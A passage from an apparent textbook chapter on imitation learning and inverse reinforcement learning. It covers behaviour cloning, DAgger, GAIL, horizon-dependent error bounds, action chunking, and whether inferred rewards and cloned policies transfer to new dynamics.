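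Kim and colleagues suggest a more direct test in which researchers deliberately change how far ahead people plan, for example by putting them under time pressure. If the method separates planning from preferences correctly, the inferred planning depth should fall while the inferred reward stays the same. If the reward changes too, either the pressure has altered what people want or the method is misclassifying the effects of hurried planning as a change in preferences.

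## How imitation learning copies behaviour without a reward

Imitation learning copies a person's behaviour without inferring their goals, so it does not need a behavioural model to separate their preferences from their mistakes. Its simplest form also needs neither a reward nor knowledge of the environment's dynamics. Problems arise when the learner acts on its own and reaches situations that the demonstrator never faced.

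### Behaviour cloning and ALVINN

Behaviour cloning turns a demonstration into a list of examples, each pairing a state with the action the demonstrator took there. An engineer chooses a family of possible policies, such as neural networks of a certain size, and a program adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. It minimises the *log loss*

loss = −Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs. If a demonstrator in room A pressed "move" 67 times out of 100, the loss is smallest when the policy gives "move" a probability of 0.67. After training, the learner feeds each new state into the policy and takes the action that comes out.

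For an action such as a steering angle, engineers often minimise the squared error instead. The best prediction is then the average of the demonstrated actions, which may be worse than any of them. If half of the drivers steer left around a tree and half steer right, the average angle steers the car into the tree. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, treats this averaging of strategies as a separate problem from a poor fit to the data.

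The best-known early example is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1989) describes the first version in *ALVINN*, which learned from computer-generated examples instead of human demonstrations. A program drew 1,200 artificial road scenes and calculated, for each one, the steering direction that would bring the van back to the middle of the road. After training on these, the network drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

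In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network on a human's driving instead of artificial scenes. The network had 960 input units, one for each pixel of a 30 × 32 camera picture, 5 hidden units, and 30 output units representing directions from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the program used the current picture as the input and the person's steering as the correct output. The network learned to drive a road in about five minutes.

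Plain copying would have failed, because a good driver stays in the middle of the road and so never shows how to return to it. Pomerleau had already warned of this in 1989. He solved it by shifting each picture sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and working out how the driver would have needed to steer from each position. On long straight stretches, the network also began to lose its ability to take curves, so the program kept a store of 200 varied scenes and replaced only 15 at a time. Both solutions relied on Pomerleau's knowledge of driving as well as on the driver's behaviour.

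### How mistakes compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much the missing recoveries can hurt performance. Suppose a task lasts T steps, its *horizon*, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. In the states the demonstrator visits, the clone chooses a different action with an average probability of e per step. Let eₜ be the probability at step t, so that the T values add up to eT.

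Until its first mistake, the clone visits only states that the demonstrator might also have visited. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ. After that, the clone may be in a state that is absent from the data, so in the worst case it does everything wrong until the end, at a cost of no more than T. Adding up the possibilities gives

extra cost ≤ T × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) = T × eT = eT²

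With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is the cost of failing at every step. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be eT = 1.

Suppose room B has a third button that drops the learner into a cellar. The demonstrator stays with the patient in B and never presses it, so the record contains nothing about the cellar stairs. Each wrong press counts as one lost step, and so does each step in the cellar. A clone that presses the button on 1 per cent of its steps in B and never finds the stairs loses about 37 of 100 steps on average. In a run of 10 steps it loses only about 0.5, so a task ten times as long leads to about seventy times the loss.

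A clone can also incur the full cost of 100. If it always errs on the first step but would copy the demonstrator perfectly on the other 99, its average error rate is still 0.01, but it spends the whole run in the cellar.

Testing the clone on fresh demonstrations does not reveal the problem, because those also contain only states the demonstrator reached. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a program that learned to steer in a racing game from a person's driving. Its errors on new examples were close to those on the training examples, yet the car soon left the road. *Physical AI* also warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot is in control.

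### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

If the learner fails in states that are missing from the data, someone can add those states. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), described by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, collects them by letting the learner make its own mistakes. It starts by cloning the expert as usual. The learner then performs the task while the expert records what they would do in each state it reaches. The program adds these corrections to all the earlier examples, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats the cycle with that policy.

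The guarantee depends on how easily the expert could recover from a mistake. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After enough rounds, roughly uT of them, at least one of the policies satisfies

extra cost ≤ uTe + a constant

Here e is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. In the cellar example, the wrong press and the climb back each add a penalty of 1, so u = 2. With an error rate of 0.01, the first term is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2. If the cellar had no stairs, u could be as large as 100, and the bound would be no better than the one for cloning.

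The proof uses regret, a concept from the study of changing rewards. Each new policy visits different states, so the learner faces a different loss in every round. A training method with low average regret must at some point produce a policy that does well in the states it visits. However, the policy now has to handle more varied situations than it did in cloning, so its error rate may be higher. Bagnell says that either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard or a good policy appears along the way.

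Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off anywhere. A human expert demonstrated the steering, and the learner computed its steering as a weighted sum of the colours in a 25 × 19 image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. The DAgger policy hardly ever fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes policies at random, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. Cloning did not improve with more data because the expert's laps were much alike. Bagnell puts its failures at three or four per lap.

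In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one, so its record had no example of what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger's Mario got stuck too, but the planner then supplied the correct action. DAgger's Mario eventually covered an average distance of about 3,000 on stages 4,200 to 4,300 long. DAgger helped less in a handwriting task, where a mistake affects only one of the inputs for the next letter. It raised the share of letters read correctly from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent.

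These improvements require much more work from the expert. Twenty laps of the kart game need about 20,000 corrections, which a person has to give while the learner steers. The learner must also be allowed to fail, which is harmless in a game but dangerous on a road. Some versions switch control back and forth between the learner and the expert, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that the resulting oscillations make it hard for the expert to respond sensibly. In HG-DAgger, another variant, the expert takes control when the situation becomes unsafe and returns it afterwards. This often works well, but long interventions can lead the system far from the states the learner would reach by itself.

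### Matching the demonstrator's frequencies

A learner can also learn to recover by trial and error, without further help from the expert, but it needs a signal that shows when its behaviour departs from the expert's. Ho and Ermon (2016) found such a signal in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* by asking why researchers infer a reward if they only want a policy.

Their answer uses the *occupancy measure*, the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. For a demonstrator who starts in A in the two original rooms, the measure is 1 for "move" in A and 9 for "stay" in B. The measure determines the policy, since dividing each value by the total for its state gives the probability of that action. Matching the whole measure therefore reproduces the behaviour, whereas matching Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations may not.

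Ho and Ermon prove that maximum-entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning matches these frequencies. If the observer considers every possible reward function and has no preference among them, IRL adjusts the reward until the policy learned from it has exactly the demonstrator's frequencies. If the observer prefers some rewards to others, the match becomes approximate, and the preference determines which differences matter most.

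Exact matching is not useful in practice because a few demonstrations cover only a tiny fraction of the states in a large task, and a learner that matched them exactly would have to avoid all the others. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a looser comparison. It trains the policy alongside a second network, the *discriminator*, which takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. The learner's reward is −log D, which is high for behaviour that looks like the demonstrator's. As in guided cost learning, training alternates between small improvements to the reward, which here comes from the discriminator, and to the policy.

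For two records of equal total size, the best possible discriminator is

D = learner's frequency / (learner's frequency + demonstrator's frequency)

Suppose the learner in the two rooms starts by choosing its actions with a coin toss. The table shows the learner's and demonstrator's frequencies, and the reward from the best discriminator, at the start and once the learner has matched the demonstrator.

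| Room and button | Demonstrator's frequency | Coin-tosser's frequency | Reward at the start | Reward after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 2.75 | 0 | Undetermined |
| A, move | 1 | 2.75 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| B, stay | 9 | 2.25 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| B, move | 0 | 2.25 | 0 | Undetermined |

At first the reward strongly favours staying in B, because the demonstrator does this four times as often as the learner. As the learner improves, that reward falls and the reward for "move" in A rises, until both equal log 2. The rewards for the other two presses could be anything, because neither the demonstrator nor the learner makes them. The final discriminator therefore cannot be used to estimate what the demonstrator wants.

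GAIL's reward therefore changes throughout training, so the convergence argument for a fixed reward does not apply. The demonstrations are the fixed standard, and the reward temporarily signals where the learner still differs from them. Ho and Ermon also limit how far the policy can move in each update, to keep noise in the training signal from changing it too much. Their proof about frequencies assumes an exact solution with finitely many states and actions, so it does not guarantee that two neural networks trained in alternation will reach such a solution.

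"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested its method, GAIL, on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 steps from expert policies trained with the true reward. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL almost always reached at least 0.7, even with few demonstrations. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 0.6. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with a simple arm.

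GAIL needs few demonstrations but many steps of interaction with the environment. In the simulator, it took about as many steps as the experts had needed to learn the tasks from the true reward. It therefore suits simulations better than real robots, which might break. Ho and Ermon suggest starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning to reduce the number of steps.

### When cloning avoids the horizon penalty

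For years, the eT² result seemed to imply that cloning was inherently worse than DAgger for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is not always so. Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic, the learner chooses among M policies that include the demonstrator's, and the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R. After n demonstrations, cloning with the log loss has, with probability 1 − δ,

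lost reward ≤ 8R log(2M/δ) / n

The horizon does not appear in this formula. With 1,000 possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.085, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. The clone and the demonstrator visit the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. The clone loses nothing in a run without a disagreement and at most R in any other run. Log loss makes the chance of a disagreement in a run shrink in proportion to 1/n, however long the run is.

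Ross and Bagnell's result still holds, because it takes the error rate per step as given. At an error rate of 0.01, 63 per cent of 100-step runs contain a mistake. Foster and colleagues instead take the number of demonstrations as given, and their bound on the chance of a mistake anywhere in a run does not grow with the run's length. This holds only if the learner uses the same policy, or at least the same parameters, at every step, because a learner that needs a separate policy for each step has more to learn in a longer run. The table shows how the bound on the lost reward grows with the horizon.

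| Total reward for a run | Shared parameters | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Stays within a fixed range | No growth | In proportion to T |
| Can grow in proportion to T | In proportion to T | In proportion to T² |

Foster and colleagues prove that when a policy uses the same parameters at every time step, even a method that can question the expert during training cannot, in general, improve on behaviour cloning. They also cloned a simulated walker and an Atari player, and found that longer horizons did not increase the loss. If the demonstrator chooses actions at random, learning is slower, and halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations.

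DAgger's success with the kart is compatible with this proof, which assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. Bagnell considers this assumption generally far too strict. In the kart experiment, a weighted sum of pixel colours could hardly reproduce everything a person does with a joystick. The clone also minimised squared error rather than log loss.

The result also assumes that the demonstrator is worth copying exactly. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who slips with probability η at each of T steps, and a learner that has to do as well as the expert would without slips. The number of demonstrations the learner needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − η)ᵀ. With η = 0.01, this factor is about 2.7 for 100 steps but about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. If the learner can ask the same expert about the states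 it reaches, the number of runs it needs grows only as a power of T. In this setting, asking for corrections has a large advantage even when the learner could represent the expert's policy perfectly.

### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' argument relies on runs in which the clone never disagrees with the demonstrator. This is possible when the clone chooses between two buttons, but one that predicts a steering angle will almost always be off by a fraction of a degree, so it usually disagrees on the first step. The outcome then depends on whether these small deviations shrink or grow. A deviation that grows by 10 per cent per step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps and about 190 million times as large after 200, whereas quadratic growth would only quadruple it between those two points.

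Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a smooth, deterministic clone's error during use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even in systems that seem safe, where the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state and any disturbance fades quickly, whether the system is left alone or controlled by the expert. Any method that learns only from the demonstrations has this problem, including IRL without further practice in the environment.

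The proof constructs two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. The actions that steady one system destabilise the other, so a learner that tries to imitate the expert will destabilise one of the two systems. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing and acting at random both eventually did better than every learned policy.

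This is a worst case that does not always occur, since the walker that Foster and colleagues cloned without a horizon penalty also had continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways to avoid it. The demonstrations can cover a wide enough range of states, the policy can commit to several actions at once, or the policy can be random in a way that depends on the state, as in the *diffusion policies* now common in robotics. But if small disturbances grow on their own, as when balancing a pole, demonstrations alone are not enough in general, whatever kind of policy the learner uses.

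Another option is to round the actions to a limited set of values, which makes them discrete. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the error this adds grows only as a power of the horizon if the system is stable and the policy satisfies a smoothness condition on its probabilities.

### Why robots predict several actions at once

Nearly all large robot policies now use *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a series of actions from a single observation and the robot carries out some or all of them before taking in a new one. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual explanation for this, which is that the robot makes fewer decisions, so its errors have fewer opportunities to compound. For example, if the robot carries out all the actions in each chunk of 20, it makes only five decisions in 100 steps.

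Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested whether chunking helps because the policy makes fewer decisions. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, they compared chunking with a *delayed* policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. The delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary cloned policy, yet it succeeded at least as often as chunking, so making fewer decisions cannot be the main reason chunking helps.

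Part of the reason is that the best predictor of a demonstrator's current action was the observation from 10 steps before, not the latest one, as we would expect if people take time to react. Using an older observation also reduces the compounding of errors, perhaps because the robot's latest deviation does not immediately affect its next action. These two effects did not fully explain the results on some tasks. A chunking policy learns to predict actions from observations of many ages, and Lazzati and colleagues found that it behaves like a group of policies whose individual errors partly cancel. Choosing a delay at random at each step matched the performance of chunking on simulated and real robots, and explicitly training a group of delayed policies did better in many settings.

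These results make cloning look more practical than the worst-case theory does. *Physical AI* also reports that clones of human demonstrations have solved tasks on which the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison failed. When a clone fails, it recommends checking data coverage, chunk length and changes in conditions before blaming supervised learning itself. A clone may also have learned the wrong cue from the demonstrations, a problem the next section covers.

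### The demonstrator's level as a ceiling

All of these methods treat the demonstrator's behaviour as correct. A demonstrator in the two rooms who presses "stay" in B 84 per cent of the time would collect more reward by always staying there. But a clone that always stayed would have an infinite log loss if the record showed the demonstrator leaving even once. GAIL's discriminator would likewise detect that the learner leaves less often than the demonstrator, and would reward it for leaving more. Imitation provides no standard for counting a departure from the demonstrator as an improvement, but an inferred reward can if it is accurate enough.

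An imitation learner can still outperform its demonstrator in ways that the demonstrations do not restrict. ALVINN learned from a person driving at about 4 miles per hour and then drove at up to 20, the van's maximum. It could drive faster than the person because it copied only the steering.

An imitator can also outperform its demonstrators by leaving out their random mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict moves from records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They achieved this by lowering the temperature when choosing a move, which makes the most probable moves even more probable. Suppose 40 out of 100 players find the best move in a position, and the other 60 are split equally among ten different mistakes. A network that matches these frequencies plays the best move 40 per cent of the time,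 but at a low temperature it plays that move almost always.

Lowering the temperature helps a copy outperform its demonstrators only if their most common action is also the best. Mira, who wants to stop smoking, buys cigarettes on most evenings, so a low-temperature copy of her would buy them every evening. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) therefore requires that the demonstrators' errors be uncorrelated. It also describes two other ways for a copy to outperform them. If each demonstrator mostly works within a speciality, the copy can combine their strengths and use the right one for each problem. If the data contain enough varied examples of combined knowledge, the copy may learn to make new combinations.

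The same paper does not cover how a system could discover skills that none of its demonstrators has. Imitation alone gives a chess program no way to favour a strong move that no one in its data played. To learn that the move is good, the program needs a measure of success, such as winning the game. Developers of language models add such a signal when they fine-tune an imitator with rewards.

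## Whether inferred rewards and copied behaviour transfer to new conditions

The usual argument for inferring a reward, even though copying behaviour is simpler, is that a reward should remain useful when conditions change. A policy specifies what to do in one setting. If a robot loses a leg, its old movements may no longer work, but a learner that has inferred the robot's goal can look for new ones. Robert Lucas made a similar argument in economics in 1976, warning that patterns in people's past behaviour may not hold when a government changes its policy, because people adapt. Economists responded by estimating things the government's policy does not change, such as people's preferences, and predicting the new behaviour from those.

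The argument works if the inferred reward is the true one. But many rewards can explain the same behaviour in one setting, and these rewards can lead to opposite behaviour in another.

### Swapping two buttons

The shaped rewards from the earlier example, with a potential of 0 in room A and 5 in room B, explain the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly. Suppose an electrician swaps the wires in room A, so that "stay" leads to B and "move" keeps the learner in A. The learner knows about the new wiring and plans with the shaped rewards.

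| Room and button | Next room | Shaped reward | Q-value, shaped reward | Q-value, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | B | 0 | 31.95 | 9 |
| A, move | A | 4.5 | 45 | 8.1 |
| B, stay | B | 0.5 | 32.45 | 10 |
| B, move | A | −5 | 35.5 | 8.1 |

The learner presses the "move" button in A forever and earns a true return of 0 instead of 9. If it starts in B, it leaves the patient and goes to A to press the button. The 4.5 was a reward for arriving in B, but the inferred reward gives it for pressing the button, which no longer leads there.

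The same shaping does no harm if it is defined over whole transitions. Going from A to B then earns 4.5, going from B to A earns −5, staying in A earns 0 and staying in B earns 0.5. After the swap, "stay" in A earns 4.5 and has a Q-value of 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, against 8.1 for "move", so the learner goes to B. The potentials cancel along whatever path the learner takes, so it doesn't matter which action leads to which state. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that two rewards rank all probability distributions over trajectories the same way if and only if they differ only by this kind of shaping and a positive scale factor.

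An observer who lets the reward depend on whole transitions faces another ambiguity, about outcomes that were rare or absent in the demonstrations. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where a step to the right goes straight ahead, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 3 for going straight and 0 for each diagonal, while another gives −3 for going straight and 3 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so no demonstration on the slippery grid can distinguish them. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, a learner maximising the first reward goes right, while one maximising the second goes left.

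They prove that if the dynamics differ at all between the two settings, a reward inferred with any of the three standard behavioural models is not guaranteed to give even the right optimal policies in the new one. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless the learner's actions don't affect what happens next. These results assume that the observer knows nothing else about the reward, so the obvious response is to assume more or collect different data.

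### Rewards that depend only on the state

Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, takes the first route. Like GAIL, it trains a policy alongside a discriminator, but it gives the discriminator a form that contains a reward. The estimated probability that an action came from the demonstrator is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

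where π is the learner's current policy and f is a trained function. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). On average, the second term is the entropy bonus, so the learner is solving an ordinary entropy-regularised problem with f as its reward.

Once the learner matches the demonstrator, D is one half everywhere, and f must equal the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. This reward is valid but useless for transfer. In the two-room example, it is the earlier reward that gives both rooms a value of 0 however the buttons work. A learner that re-optimises this reward with the same entropy bonus will therefore press "move" in A 67 per cent of the time both before and after the swap, as a clone of the demonstrator would.

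Fu and colleagues avoid this by splitting f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h absorbs the potential shaping, and g is the reward that the learner takes to the new setting. The learned g provably equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and every pair of states is connected by a chain in which each two neighbours can both directly follow some common state. The two rooms meet the last condition, because both A and B can follow A. A board game with alternating turns does not, because no position can be followed both by one with White to move and by one with Black to move.

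They also state that a reward can work under all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. This is too strong, because a reward for being in B plus shaping defined over transitions also works under all dynamics.

In the main experiment, researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Using the state-only reward inferred by adversarial IRL, the ant learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. An ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and the policy GAIL had learned for the intact ant scored −58.8. This comparison favours adversarial IRL because its ant could practise in the new body and GAIL's could not. But practice alone does not explain the result, because ants that practised with rewards from an older adversarial method scored about −44.

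A reward restricted to states can't account for factors such as the effort of an action. On a simulated running cheetah whose body did not change, the restriction reduced the score from 1,840 to 892.

### Demonstrations under several conditions

An observer can avoid this restriction by watching the same demonstrator under different dynamics. In the two rooms, watching an entropy-regularised demonstrator with both the old and the new wiring would determine all four rewards up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues' test checks whether two environments differ enough for this, but it requires the demonstrator's exact policy in each.

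When the record of the expert's behaviour is finite, a pair of environments can pass the test and still yield a reward that fails in a new one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, where the expert gets a reward of 1 for being in the second. Actions have no effect in one environment and a very small effect in the other. The pair passes the test, but the expert's behaviour hardly depends on the reward, so a reward with the opposite sign fits almost as well. In a third environment, where actions matter, a learner with the reversed reward heads for the wrong state.

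They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment leaves certain changes to the reward undetectable, namely potential shaping under its own dynamics. If these changes point in very different directions in the two environments, only a constant goes undetected in both. If the directions are nearly parallel, a large change can be almost undetectable in both. With θ as the angle between them, the loss under any new dynamics is at most

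loss ≤ ε / (c × sin²(θ/2))

Here ε is the larger of the two experts' shortfalls from the optimum under the inferred reward, and c depends on the task. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. The experiment used a grid with wind from two directions and up to a million demonstrations. Stronger wind made the two environments more different, and the inferred reward transferred better.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that a reward inferred from a single expert transfers approximately to similar dynamics, with a loss that grows as the dynamics diverge. Their result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's negative result because it assumes that rewards are limited in size and do not depend on the next state. But the guarantees are weak in practice. For the usual entropy bonus, one factor in the bound for two experts is exp(2R/(λ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest reward, λ is the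 temperature and γ is the discount factor. With R = 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 485 million.

### Choosing the conditions to watch

If different conditions reveal different things about the reward, a learner can need fewer demonstrations by choosing the conditions well. A laboratory can easily change the friction or weight of an object, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner picks dynamics from a fixed list in each round, and the expert demonstrates the task under them. The paper's definition of dynamics includes the starting states. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and its unknown weights are the same under all the dynamics.

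Demonstrations are informative about a change in the weights if that change would noticeably alter the expert's behaviour. For each entry P on the list, the learner finds the change v for which P has most to add:

gain(P) = max over v of [ information about v from P / information about v so far ]

The method then collects a demonstration under the P with the largest gain. Calculating the gain requires a rough estimate of the reward, so the method starts with a warm-up phase that goes through the list in order.

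Villin and colleagues prove that the loss under any P is at most P's gain multiplied by a factor for statistical error, and that the largest gain falls with more rounds. After n rounds, the loss under every entry on the list is roughly proportional to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves it. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. If only one entry in 100 is informative, a learner that goes through the list in order wastes 99 of every 100 demonstrations.

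The bound has a second term for dynamics that are not on the list, and more demonstrations cannot reduce it. This term covers the parts of the reward that cannot be inferred from demonstrations under any of the listed dynamics. For example, if every entry on the list had the original wiring in room A, the expert's behaviour could never rule out the shaped reward that fails after the swap.

In one experiment the list contained 100 random mazes with the same three goals. The version without the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60. The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the ordinary squares were equally rewarding.

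Another experiment used random MDPs with 20 states and five actions. The researchers gave each method 100 demonstrations from ten sets of dynamics, then tested it on 1,000 new sets. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the first column, the ten training sets all differed substantially from one another, and in the second, some were similar and others very different.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
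|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, each condition in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one condition | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning, one condition | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Robust imitation, several conditions | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| GAIL, one condition | 26.62 | 96.06 |

When both methods saw only one set of dynamics, the cloned policy transferred better than the inferred reward. In the first column, an imitator trained under several conditions also easily beat IRL trained under one, so the variety of the demonstrations mattered more than whether the learner inferred a reward. These results fit poorly with the usual argument that the reward itself makes transfer possible.

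The choice of conditions made little difference when all were about equally informative. The theory requires a warm-up that the experiments suggest is unnecessary. The method must also compute an optimal policy for every set of dynamics it uses. So far Villin and colleagues have tested it only on small problems with simulated experts, whose temperature the learner knew. A human expert would have to want the same thing in every maze, including the impossible ones.

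### Acting on a reward that remains ambiguous

Sometimes nobody can collect more demonstrations, and the learner has to choose among the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three strategies. The learner can pick any reward that fits and hope for the best, plan for the least favourable one, or plan for the average. They prefer the average, which they call the *centroid*, over a bounded set of rewards constructed so that no policy is favoured in advance. It has a simple formula for each type of demonstrator:

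- optimal: 1 for the demonstrated action in each state visited, 0 for the other actions there
- entropy-regularised: log π(a | s)
- Boltzmann-rational: log π(a | s) minus the logarithm of the largest action probability in that state

Planning with the centroid gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward in the original setting, but often not after the button swap. For an optimal demonstrator, "move" in A has a Q-value of 10 and "stay" has 9, so the learner stays in A forever. The Boltzmann-rational centroid leads to the same mistake. Planning with the entropy-regularised centroid but no entropy bonus does send the learner to B, but only because the demonstrator was more predictable there, which makes the penalties in B smaller.

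Lazzati and Metelli ran a similar test on a 10 × 10 grid, reversing the effects of the arrow actions. The resulting policies repeated the demonstrator's actions as far as possible. That is a sensible default if the actions themselves mattered but wrong if the demonstrator was trying to reach a particular place, and the average can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) resolves the ambiguity in the reward by assuming its value for one reference action in every state, and concentrates on statistical error. The usual procedure then estimates the remaining rewards from the demonstrations and plans in the new setting with those estimates held fixed, so any fitting error carries over into the plan. The paper's coupled method solves the equations for both settings together, which cancels most of the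 effect of small fitting errors but does not remove errors in the estimated dynamics.

The coupled method was tested on a 128-state simulator of sepsis treatment, with "no treatment" as the reference action. With 2,500 demonstrated episodes, it reduced the average squared error in the state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The loss from the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so the much more accurate values hardly improved the treatment decisions.

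Transfer also depends on the reward assumed for the reference action. If an observer of the two rooms assumed that "stay" always earns 0, the inferred rewards would be 9 for "move" in A and −10 for "move" in B. After the swap, the learner would again press "move" in A forever, however accurately it had estimated those numbers.

### Causal confusion in imitation

Clones have a related problem, because several rules can fit the demonstrations equally well, and some depend on cues that did not affect the demonstrator's choice. Suppose a lamp in the two rooms shows which button the demonstrator pressed last. The demonstrator starts in A, presses "move" once, and then presses "stay" 99 times. The rule "repeat the last press" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 presses after the first. A clone that relies on the lamp will press "move" in A, press it again in B, and go back and forth forever. Without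 the lamp, the clone would have had to base its choice on the room, and would have behaved correctly.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed that extra information can make cloned policies worse in this way, both on control benchmarks and in realistic driving settings. Cloning learns which observations accompany an action, not which ones cause it. This matters once the clone takes control, because its own actions then change the observations. The paper's remedy is to intervene, either by trying out policies in the environment or by asking the expert. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the method as first training policies for many possible sets of causes, then using the interventions to find the right set.

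*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) uses image features with 153,600 components. These have 2¹⁵³⁶⁰⁰ possible subsets, too many to test, so its method learns which components to use during training. The resulting policy generalised better than the standard one. When the researchers gave this policy all the components, its success rate fell to 2 per cent. This is weak evidence that the extra information was harmful, because the policy had had little training with all the components present.

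Similar failures occur in many systems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving policies that learn from the speedometer that a stopped car stays stopped, and robot policies that respond to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. Asking the expert for corrections, as DAgger does, is a general solution but a laborious one, and the other solutions have each been specific to one case. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about the cause, with some attributing these failures to errors that compound through feedback rather than to confusion about causes. The two explanations are hard to separate because a policy that relies on a wrong cue often fails by reaching unfamiliar states.

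Practising in the original environment does not necessarily help a learner cope with new conditions. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) tested imitation methods with misleading information, such as the learner's previous action, added to the observations. All the standard methods tested failed, including GAIL, but a method that also planned ahead during use was much more robust.

Inferred rewards can depend on the wrong cue too. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may locate the cup by looking at the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl. A reward inferred from the same demonstrations could just as easily be for reaching a spot beside the bowl. *Causal Machine Learning* reports that rewards learned from human comparisons depended on the wrong cues in this way on three robot tasks, even with many comparisons.

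### New starting states, new dynamics and new tasks

Inferring a reward has its clearest advantage over copying behaviour when only the starting state changes. Suppose an optimal demonstrator starts in room B and always stays there, never pressing the "move" button that would take it to room A. A learner that copies the demonstrator has no data about room A and can only guess what to do there. But a learner that assumes the reward depends only on the room can infer that B is at least as rewarding as A, since the demonstrator would otherwise have left. If it starts in A, it should therefore press "move". Unlike copying, this inference requires knowing what the buttons do.

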